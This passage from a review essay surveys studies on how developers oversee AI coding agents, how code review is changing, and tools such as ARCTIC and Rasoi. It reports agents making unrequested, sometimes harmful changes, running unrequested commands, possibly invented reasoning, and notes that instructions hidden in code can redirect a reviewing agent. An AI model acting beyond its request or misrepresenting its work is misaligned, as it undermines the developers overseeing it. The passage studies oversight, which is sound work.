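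In an earlier study, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Participants reported spending less time on most development tasks, especially writing code, and the balance of their work shifted modestly toward checking. The researchers propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. Participants continued to report higher productivity, but they also found it harder to stay absorbed in their work and felt more mental strain. Both surveys predate day-long sessions, so they describe the start of this change.

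### What would earn an agent more freedom

Wu and colleagues also asked developers an open-ended question about what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. One respondent wanted autonomy to be "bounded, observable and reversible", and the researchers used those words to sort the 175 usable answers. An answer could fall into several categories.

| Category | What people asked for | Share of answers |
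|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Correct work that fits the project | 66% |
| Observable | A view of what the agent does and why | 35% |
| Bounded | Permissions, approval points and protected data | 34% |
| Reversible | Rollback, checkpoints, sandboxes and other limits on damage | 19% |

59% of the answers mentioned at least one of the last three. The 19% covers both rollback and sandboxes, which limit damage without undoing anything. Answers to an open question also reflect what comes to mind first. Developers whose editor already has a restore button may see no need to ask for one, particularly if they don't know how much a checkpoint leaves out.

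About two thirds of the developers (65%) had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or took a wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This difference may partly explain why developers pay more attention to the code than to the commands.

### Seventeen interviews

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers, each lasting about an hour, in July and August 2025. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. All 17 developers used agents at least weekly in their jobs, and most were experienced programmers.

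The researchers describe four forms of oversight. The first happens before any request, when a developer sets the agent's permissions and writes standing instructions. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another had not "messed around" with the default settings. The second is planning with the agent, which includes splitting a task into pieces small enough to test separately. Several developers put effort into planning so that they would have less to review and repair later.

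The third form, watching the agent work, was rare. Most developers never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it ran, and those who looked at the logs did so briefly. They relied instead on rough signs of trouble, such as a run taking unusually long. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly, a reason that would not apply to a 30-hour run.

The developers talked most about the fourth form, review after the work. Some were strict, including one who claimed to read and approve every line because the code had to fit into a larger system. Others admitted they let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Asking for a correction also means more reading, because the agent may change other code while fixing the fault, and the developer then feels obliged to review everything again.

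The developers coped by taking shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Many skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd. When the work involved a library or language they didn't know, they tended to trust the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". That developer could truthfully report in a survey that they read all the code, despite having little experience with the language.

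The fourth shortcut was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer always had the agent run the tests and show the results, because bad results are easier to spot than bad code. Another argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured exactly what the designer wanted. That is true under those conditions, but they seldom hold. The hidden defects in Dissanayake's experiment, for example, passed every supplied test. Several interviewees accepted that the shortcut depends on the quality of the tests.

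Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That is fair to the developers, but it does not make the shortcuts safe, and the interviews include no count of the faults that developers missed when using them.

### Nineteen developers at work

Observing developers avoids some of the problems with self-reports. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft employees using Cursor's agent on open-source projects they had already contributed to. In sessions of about an hour, the developers worked on 33 real bugs and feature requests, thinking aloud while they controlled a researcher's computer remotely. Most had never used Cursor before.

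Participants followed the agent's steps live for 84% of their requests. After responses that changed code, they examined the diff 67% of the time and read the agent's explanation 31%. They rejected changes after only 10% of these responses. A warm-up exercise had introduced the button for returning to an earlier checkpoint, but they used it on 15% of the issues.

When the code was wrong, participants usually asked the agent to fix it. About half of their requests for code were to correct something the agent had already written. One participant concluded afterward that this can waste time, and that it would be better to explain the task in more detail or go back to an earlier point. Few participants did either during the session, even though going back took one click.

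Participants solved 16 of 29 issues, not counting four they dropped for unrelated reasons. Some ways of working had much better results than others.

| Way of working | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Gave the agent one step at a time | 83% |
| Handed over the whole issue at once | 38% |
| Wrote some of the code by hand | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Wrote none of the code by hand | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Shared their own knowledge of the project | 14 of 22 (64%) |
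| Shared only the issue and error messages | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Tested or debugged by hand | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Did not test or debug by hand | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Working step by step took more effort, averaging 11 requests per issue instead of 7. But the developer had less to review each time and could catch a mistake before the agent built on it. Zhou and colleagues' experiment on the timing of checks supports the same conclusion.

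The comparison is weaker than it appears from the percentages. Participants chose their own approach, so those who worked in steps may have known the code better or picked more suitable issues. An issue counted as solved if the participant was satisfied with the change, even if they had missed a fault in it. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind the models of late 2026, and current agents would finish many more of these issues from a single request. The advantage of small diffs may last longer, because it depends on the reader as well as the model.

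Two incidents in these sessions came from commands rather than code, so rejecting a diff would not have helped. One participant was reading a test log when the agent ran new tests that nobody had requested, and the log disappeared. Another gave up on an issue after a long series of commands damaged the programming environment.

### Reviewing more, less thoroughly

People who supervise an agent often pass the result to a colleague for review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied these reviewers at one large software company in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they did many reviews, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. About 9% of the people they emailed took part.

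The table shows the share of reviewers who had each problem in at least half of cases, and how reviewers who had worked before AI-assisted coding thought the problem had changed.

| Problem | At least half the time | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Their review was less thorough than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
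| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

One interviewee said that hurried authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another used to read a trusted colleague's code less closely, but now felt that every pull request needed as much scrutiny as an intern's. Of those surveyed, 56% found reviewing more draining than before, while 24% disagreed.

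Shallower review can be as good as closer review. Most reviewers (71%) said they now concentrate on things like design and intent, and some interviewees welcomed this because automated tools had already removed the small errors. But reviewers who work this way can miss faults that are too small to affect the design and too subtle for the tools to catch. One interviewee's team merged an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem, and only then noticed that it would have broken email viewing for nearly everyone.

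Most reviewers who used AI to review said it made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), yet they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not used it. Newman and colleagues think this is because overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI, and the interviews support this explanation. Even so, the survey gives no sign that these tools have brought the workload back under control.

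### Who bears the cost

The measure Newman's respondents most often named as helpful was having authors check their own pull requests before submitting them. This returns some of the work to the person who saved time by using an agent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examines the shift of work from authors to reviewers through a survey of 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. Of these, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

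The researchers use "reviewability debt" to mean the work reviewers inherit when a change looks finished but its author has not explained it, tested it properly or taken responsibility for it. A typical case might be a 2,000-line change with a polished description, submitted by someone who cannot say why a particular file changed. The author might have worked that out in ten minutes with the session still open, but it could take a reviewer an hour. One respondent complained of authors "treating the reviewer as a human debugger to clean up after their bot".

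Respondents also rated how likely they would be to accept various changes without further explanation if all automated checks had passed. For refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, 52% were likely to accept a person's change but only 20% an AI's. Tests can miss an accidental change in behaviour, so the reviewer has to rely on the author having thought about it. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8% for a person's change and 5% for an AI's.

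These gaps probably exaggerate the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI always came second, which invited people to contrast their answers, and its wording put more emphasis on explanation by a person.

Few respondents wanted to reject AI-written work. They were more likely to put off a review if the description was vague (65%) or if the change was very large and had not been split up (51%). A developer can avoid both problems by having the agent make small commits and by writing the description themselves. When the same person launches the agent, reviews its work and merges it, as Raida and Hou found in most agent pull requests, nobody else will do the reading that person skips, and they will have to do it later when something breaks.

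### Comparing reports with behaviour

People's accounts of how closely they watch an agent depend heavily on the setting. The interviewees rarely watched, 57% of Wu's respondents said they watched the output and intervened when needed, and Kumar's participants followed most of the agent's work (84%). But Kumar's participants had a researcher on the call, an unfamiliar tool and nothing else to do for an hour. Their figure is probably close to the most that anyone would watch, and it doesn't show how closely people watch ten hours into a session.

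Reports and behaviour agree better on approvals. Among respondents, 64% admit to approving actions without close review, and Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to logs. These admissions are probably more trustworthy than claims of careful review, because people have little reason to invent a careless habit. If respondents shade their answers to look responsible, the true share is higher than 64%.

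Reviewers' stated standards for AI-written code are harder to confirm. Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they would want more explanation from an AI, but the 447 engineers in Butler's experiment rated the same code no differently when a note said its author had used AI. These results don't quite conflict, because Butler's note described a person who had used a tool, while Rahman's question concerned code that was substantially AI-made. Reviewers may also describe themselves as more lenient than their projects' policies are. Only 13% of Rahman's respondents said they would close a newcomer's pull request that looked like unedited AI output, but Rahman and colleagues cite a separate analysis of projects' written AI policies in which closing pull requests was the most common countermeasure.

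Developers can also be wrong about their own work without trying to impress anyone. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares survey answers with logs from code editors. Half of the respondents reported no change in how often they edited code, but deletions in the logs rose much faster among AI users than among non-users. Khojah's participants may have made a similar mistake when they said they had read AI-labelled code more thoroughly.

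Who a study interviews affects its findings as much as how honestly they answer. Newman's interviewees, who had the heaviest review loads, complained that code authors were ignoring their comments more than before. In the broader survey at the same company, more people said this had become less common (31%) than more common (24%).

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about their use of AI-written code. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and all but one had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such cases. This may mean that careful reading catches more bugs, but people can't report missed bugs they haven't discovered, so no survey can measure what share of bugs reviewers catch.

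## Trials of tools that direct a reviewer's attention

Developers who can't read a whole change have to choose which parts to read, often with little idea where the faults are. Several new tools try to guide that choice. Meta built one called ARCTIC and introduced it to its engineers in stages in spring 2026. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and how well it performed.

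### How ARCTIC compares a change with the request

ARCTIC begins by inferring why the developer wanted the change. A language model reads the developer's conversation with the agent, any plan the agent wrote, the title and description of the change, and linked documents. It isn't given the code, because an intent inferred from the code would tend to match the code. In one of the researchers' examples, the summary of a change is that it adds a five-second timeout to a call to an outside service, while the intent is to keep the application from hanging when that service stops responding.

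ARCTIC then performs a step called backtranslation, in which a model reads the diff but not the conversation or the description, and lists in plain language what the change does.

Another model compares that list with the intent. It checks whether the change meets each goal fully, partly or not at all, and looks for changes nobody requested. Helpful extras, such as adding a missing safety check, don't count against the agent, but risky ones do. The result is a drift score from 0 to 100, where 0 means the change does what the developer wanted.

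A component called Spotlight chooses the parts of the change that most need reading. One pass proposes candidates, and a second discards those that fail any of five tests, including whether the criticism is correct and whether a senior engineer would accept it. Spotlight ranks the rest by severity and shows the top few with its reasons.

Suppose a developer tells an agent that customers keep asking support for copies of their invoices, so it should let them download their own and make sure nobody can see anyone else's. ARCTIC might produce this comparison:

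| Inferred intent | What the code does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can get copies without contacting support | Adds a download button to the account page | Met |
| Customers can see only their own invoices | Returns any invoice when given its number | Not met |
| (none) | Removes the page that support staff use to resend invoices | Unrequested and harmful |

Missing one of the two goals would give the change a score between 51 and 75, the band for significant drift. Removing the support page would push the score above 75, into major drift, because Meta's scoring guide lists deleted functionality as an example of a severe unrequested change. Spotlight should rank the code that returns any invoice near the top of its list.

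Suppose the agent did write an ownership check, but the check compares the customer's number with itself and so always passes. The description of the code might still read "checks that the invoice belongs to the customer", and the drift score would be close to zero. The score is better suited to finding a missing or extra task than a mistake in carrying out a requested one. The rounding fault in the earlier billing example could go undetected for the same reason, since the code does convert prices to cents. Spotlight complements the drift score by looking for faults of this kind.

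The intent ARCTIC infers can also be biased toward the agent's account, because some of the sources are the agent's own words. If an agent mentions in the sixth hour that it will handle only domestic customers, and the developer doesn't notice, ARCTIC might treat that narrower goal as what the developer wanted.

### Agreement with human drift scores

The researchers tested ARCTIC's inferred intents on 121 AI-written changes for which a member of the team had written down the true goals. A language model judged that about 88% of the inferred intents matched a listed goal and that ARCTIC found about 88% of the listed goals. During the rollout, engineers approved 101 of the 112 intent summaries they rated.

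For drift, people scored 118 changes, which the researchers had chosen to cover all five bands fairly evenly. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Band | Changes people put here | Changes ARCTIC put here | Both agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect alignment (0–10) | 24 | 21 | 20 |
| Minor drift (11–25) | 18 | 24 | 14 |
| Moderate drift (26–50) | 20 | 21 | 7 |
| Significant drift (51–75) | 25 | 19 | 9 |
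| Major drift (76–100) | 31 | 33 | 26 |
| Total | 118 | 118 | 76 (64.4%) |

ARCTIC was good at recognizing very good and very bad changes, but of the 45 changes that people rated as moderate or significant drift, it put only 16 in the right band. People agreed with 20 of its 21 ratings of "perfectly aligned", which is encouraging for reviewers who want to read less when the score is low.

Maddila and colleagues emphasize another measure, quadratic weighted kappa, on which ARCTIC scored 0.907. This measure penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

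kappa = 1 − (average squared distance ÷ average squared distance expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Disagreements are weighted by the square of their distance, so one band counts as 1, two bands as 4 and four bands as 16. The published figures imply that 40 of the 42 disagreements were by one band and 2 were by two bands, which gives an average squared distance of (40 × 1 + 2 × 4) ÷ 118, or 0.407. If ARCTIC had assigned the same number of changes to each band at random, the average would have been about 4.37, so kappa is 1 − 0.407 ÷ 4.37, or 0.907.

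The score of 0.907 is high partly because the sample contained so many extreme cases. Suppose that in everyday use people and ARCTIC each rated 80% of changes as perfectly aligned and 20% as having minor drift, and gave the same rating to 80% of changes. They would agree exactly more often than in Meta's test, but kappa would be only about 0.38. The score is good evidence that ARCTIC can tell a faithful change from a failed one, but weaker evidence that it can detect small differences among mostly acceptable changes, which are probably what reviewers see most.

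### Where Spotlight points

The Spotlight trial used 298 real changes written with AI tools. Human reviewers had found at least one problem in 208 of them. The other 90 were final versions, taken after the author had fixed the problems and reviewers had nothing more to add.

| Measure | Meta's earlier AI reviewer | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged a change that had a known problem | 23.9% | 58.2% |
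| Put one of its top five findings on a known defect | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| Raised nothing on a clean change (calculated) | 95% | 62% |
| Time to first result | 5.6 minutes | 55 seconds |

Spotlight was faster than the earlier tool and pointed to the right place about three times as often. Even so, its top five findings included the right place for only about 20 of the 208 problematic changes (9.8%).

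The third row is based on the assumption that the published overall scores are simple averages. If they are, Spotlight raised concerns about 38% of the clean changes, compared with 5% for the earlier tool. Maddila and colleagues write that both tools handled clean changes well, but given these figures, Spotlight seems to have caught more problems partly by commenting more often.

The test may understate Spotlight's ability because it counts only defects that a human reviewer had mentioned. A real fault that the reviewers missed would count as a false alarm. In the earlier test that used bugs people later confirmed, the best AI reviewer did much better, also with five comments per change. But Meta's researchers had removed any problem that a reviewer couldn't have identified from the diff alone, which should have made the test easier. They would probably have left out the `KEEP_DAYS` fault,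 since recognizing it requires reading the cleanup code in another file.

Spotlight's priorities come from Meta's analysis of what human reviewers care about. Correctness accounted for 44.4% of human comments but 25.5% of comments from the earlier AI tool, and security accounted for 19.1% and 2.0% respectively. The AI tool commented far more on standards and design than humans did. The comparison is uneven because the human sample included only comments that had led to a code change, while the AI sample included comments that developers had ignored. Bacchelli and Bird, who didn't select comments this way, found that only a small proportion of review comments concerned defects.

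### What happened in the rollout

Meta displayed the drift score in a new opt-in review screen. The researchers examined 193 pairs of successive versions of a change where the earlier version had scored above 25 and the goal had stayed much the same. Drift fell by an average of 11.82 points between versions. It fell 5.76 points more when the author had seen the score, which works out to about 14.8 points for the 94 pairs in that group and 9.0 for the other 99.

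This is weak evidence that the score made the difference. The researchers acknowledge that the authors who saw it had chosen the new screen, and may have been more careful or had easier changes to fix. If the score had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance 2.6% of the time (a one-sided p-value of 0.026). Counting equally large gaps in the other direction would double this to about 5%, and a test less sensitive to extreme cases gave 6.3%.

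ARCTIC infers the intent from the description, so an author can also lower the score by rewriting the description to fit the code. The researchers excluded pairs whose inferred intent had changed substantially, which limits this problem but may not eliminate it.

In the last stage, Meta let some authors review their own work. If the signals looked good, the author could declare the change correct and merge it without waiting for a colleague. Authors made this declaration for 37% of eligible changes, and merged 76% of those without waiting.

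Nobody has traced a defect to a self-reviewed change, but Meta reverted 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones. Changes qualify for self-review because they look safe, so one would expect a lower rate. Maddila and colleagues call the difference acceptable for an early version, but they don't say how many changes it covers. If 0.33% means one reverted change in 300, the ordinary rate would produce at least that many about 40% of the time. If it means 10 in 3,000, that probability falls to about 4%.

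A count of zero defects is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A defect is counted only after someone notices it and traces it to its source, and the self-review option was only a few months old.

### Drawing the structure of a change

*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more visual tool, built at Columbia University, that draws a program as a map of its parts and the connections between them. After each change by an agent, the tool marks which parts and connections are new, modified or removed. A developer can start with an overview and zoom in to individual components.

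Twelve regular users of coding agents tried Rasoi for a week on their own projects. One had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust". Rasoi's map showed a deletion, and the developer discovered that the agent had removed a warning sound. Another had asked an agent to split a program into modules, but the map showed no new parts at any level. That made the developer suspicious before running the code, which turned out to be broken.

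A text diff would also have shown the deleted sound, as red lines among the other changes, but the map made the deletion easier to notice by counting it separately. Missing work is harder to spot in a text diff, which can be full of edits even when the agent hasn't done what the developer asked.

After the week, 10 of the 12 agreed that Rasoi had made them more confident in their own understanding of the program, but only 2 agreed that it had increased their trust in the agent. Sahni and colleagues consider this a good outcome for an oversight tool. It is better than the reverse, but confidence does not show that their understanding was accurate. In Dissanayake's experiment, most people who left a hidden defect in the code were confident in their work.

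The researchers didn't plant any faults, and each person worked on a different project, so they could not measure the share of faults people caught or compare the maps with ordinary diffs. The maps also have a built-in weakness, because the coding agent supplies their content. Rasoi instructs the agent to describe the program's structure and compares successive descriptions. If the agent overlooks a module, the developer won't see it on the map. A changed setting or a wrong rounding function might not appear either, because neither alters the structure.

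In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) combined several of these ideas in a prototype they designed with 17 practitioners. The prototype shows an overview, then risk ratings for each file, and finally "chunks", the smallest groups of edits that someone can apply without breaking the program or its tests. Chunks would help with the problem described earlier, where undoing one edit breaks four others that depend on it.

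In a survey of 43 people who watched a video of the prototype but didn't get to use it, 63% expected it to reduce their review effort. The researchers had discarded another 54 responses as AI-written. The prototype also includes an AI "judge" that marks risky code with traffic lights. Heander and colleagues point out that the judge's verdicts also come from a language model, so they are as hard to verify as the code being assessed.

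### The case for continuing to read diffs

A drift score, a map and a traffic light are all a model's account of a change, and someone who reads only that account can't tell if it misdescribes the code. This is a good reason to keep the diff, which shows the change itself, available whatever else a tool displays.

Osmani (2026) observes in *Agentic Code Review* that teams used to learn how their software worked as a side effect of reading one another's diffs. A study cited in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) found that coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent. A team that understands its code poorly could have trouble repairing a failure, even if an AI reviewer had caught most of the bugs.

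Human reviewers also contribute things that AI tools seldom do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that more than 95% of comments by AI reviewers were about improving code or finding defects, while people also tried to understand the change, discussed tests and shared knowledge. Projects adopted 56.5% of code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI. Some developers may ignore automated comments, so these rates don't measure how many suggestions were right.

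Reviewers may not be able to read all the code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduced the company's AI reviewer, describes customers whose pull requests often "get skims rather than deep reads". JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) explains that it is rational to read every line because a model presents them all with the same apparent confidence, but that the work grows with the amount of code.

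Some supporters of human review therefore propose a more limited role for people. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) would have people supervise a set of AI reviewers and keep control of the key decisions. They cite evidence that reviewers assisted by AI find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones. If that is right, a tool that produces a long list of comments could use up the attention that a serious fault needs. Their proposal still depends on people understanding enough to make the key decisions well, and they offer it as a vision, without a trial.

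### Showing how the agent got there

*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) argues that supervisors should see the agent's process alongside its code. Under this proposal, someone first writes the project's design rules in machine-readable form. A monitor records the agent's stated reasoning, the commands it runs and their results. The system then turns this record into a graph and flags steps that conflict with the rules.

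The paper's example is a web application in which all database requests must go through one module. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue by caching its data. The agent does so, but its code queries the database directly. The catalogue gets faster, the tests pass, and the diff shows an ordinary-looking query. But the agent's recorded plan includes querying the database directly to save time, so the graph flags the conflict.

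Catching such shortcuts early would help with the slow decline Horthy describes. The record also includes the commands a diff leaves out, though a supervisor may read it too late to prevent damage.

But a reviewer doesn't really need the agent's reasoning in the database example. Once the rule is machine-readable, an ordinary automated check could search the code for queries in the wrong place. The reasoning would be more useful where nobody had thought to write a rule. An agent might turn off a slow test because it assumed the test was obsolete, and the diff would show the change but not the assumption behind it.

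The model's stated reasoning may also be invented, as Heander and colleagues warn. A session that lasts for days produces a great deal of reasoning, and the developers Dhanorkar's team interviewed rarely read it even for short tasks. The graph condenses the record to make it readable, so the supervisor again relies on a summary.

The most unusual part of the proposal is a check on reviewers, who should be able to reconstruct the agent's main steps on their own. If they can't, the team should treat that as a warning. This would test their understanding directly, which clicking "approve" doesn't do. The paper reports no trial with developers, so it is unclear whether they would tolerate such a test at the end of a long day.

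### Handing review to agents

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can now do everything teams want from code review, including finding defects, enforcing standards and spreading knowledge, at lower cost. Monperrus considers having people review agent-written code a dead end, because the queue grows as the agents speed up, and overloaded reviewers approve whatever looks plausible. The team then spends effort on review without getting the protection it is meant to provide. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated software in which a named person has to take responsibility.

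Much of the experimental evidence on human reviewers supports this criticism, but that doesn't mean agents would do better. Monperrus presents no new experiment, and much of the evidence in the paper concerns agents' ability to fix reported problems, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported.

Monperrus answers several objections:

- An agent may miss a defect and approve the change without expressing any doubt. Monperrus recommends using several independent agents and training them to admit uncertainty.
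- A model may overlook the same kinds of fault that it tends to write. Monperrus suggests specialized models for security review.
- Someone could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code. Monperrus concedes that no complete defence exists.
- Agents may not understand a system's long-term design. Monperrus replies that design documents and separate design reviews protect it better than reading individual diffs does.

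How much a second agent helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each misses 20% of faults, 4% get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 20% when they miss the same faults. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) checked personal logs of 51 reviews in which a second model examined a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one person's records, but they are a reason to use different models for writing and reviewing.

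*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, which was sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Of the respondents, 47% said their organizations used coding agents to review the code those agents had written, and 14% said their organizations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, in November, according to *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026).

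Agents now do most of the reading in code review for Anthropic's Claude Code team. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explains that some agents search each pull request for bugs and others vote on the findings. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one or none. Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%.

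That is a good result, with some qualifications. If the number of pull requests exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes. Faults in September's changes also had less time to surface before the article appeared in October. And the team can often switch off a faulty feature without reverting its code, so some failures may not show up in the share reverted.

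The Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). That was probably true of most large programs before agents existed, but a team that reads less of its code will know less of it.

Some systems automate review only for changes the company considers safe. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a separate Meta system that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Meta reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Since RADAR selects low-risk changes, these rates would probably be lower even if its review found nothing. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that none of 671 low-risk pull requests needed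 reverting. With that sample, the true revert rate could still be as high as 0.6%, above the 0.33% for ARCTIC's self-reviewed changes.

All of these arrangements depend on software that can identify which changes are safe to leave unread. The dangerous `KEEP_DAYS` edit was a single line in a settings file, so a classifier based on the size of a change would let it through without anyone seeing the diff.
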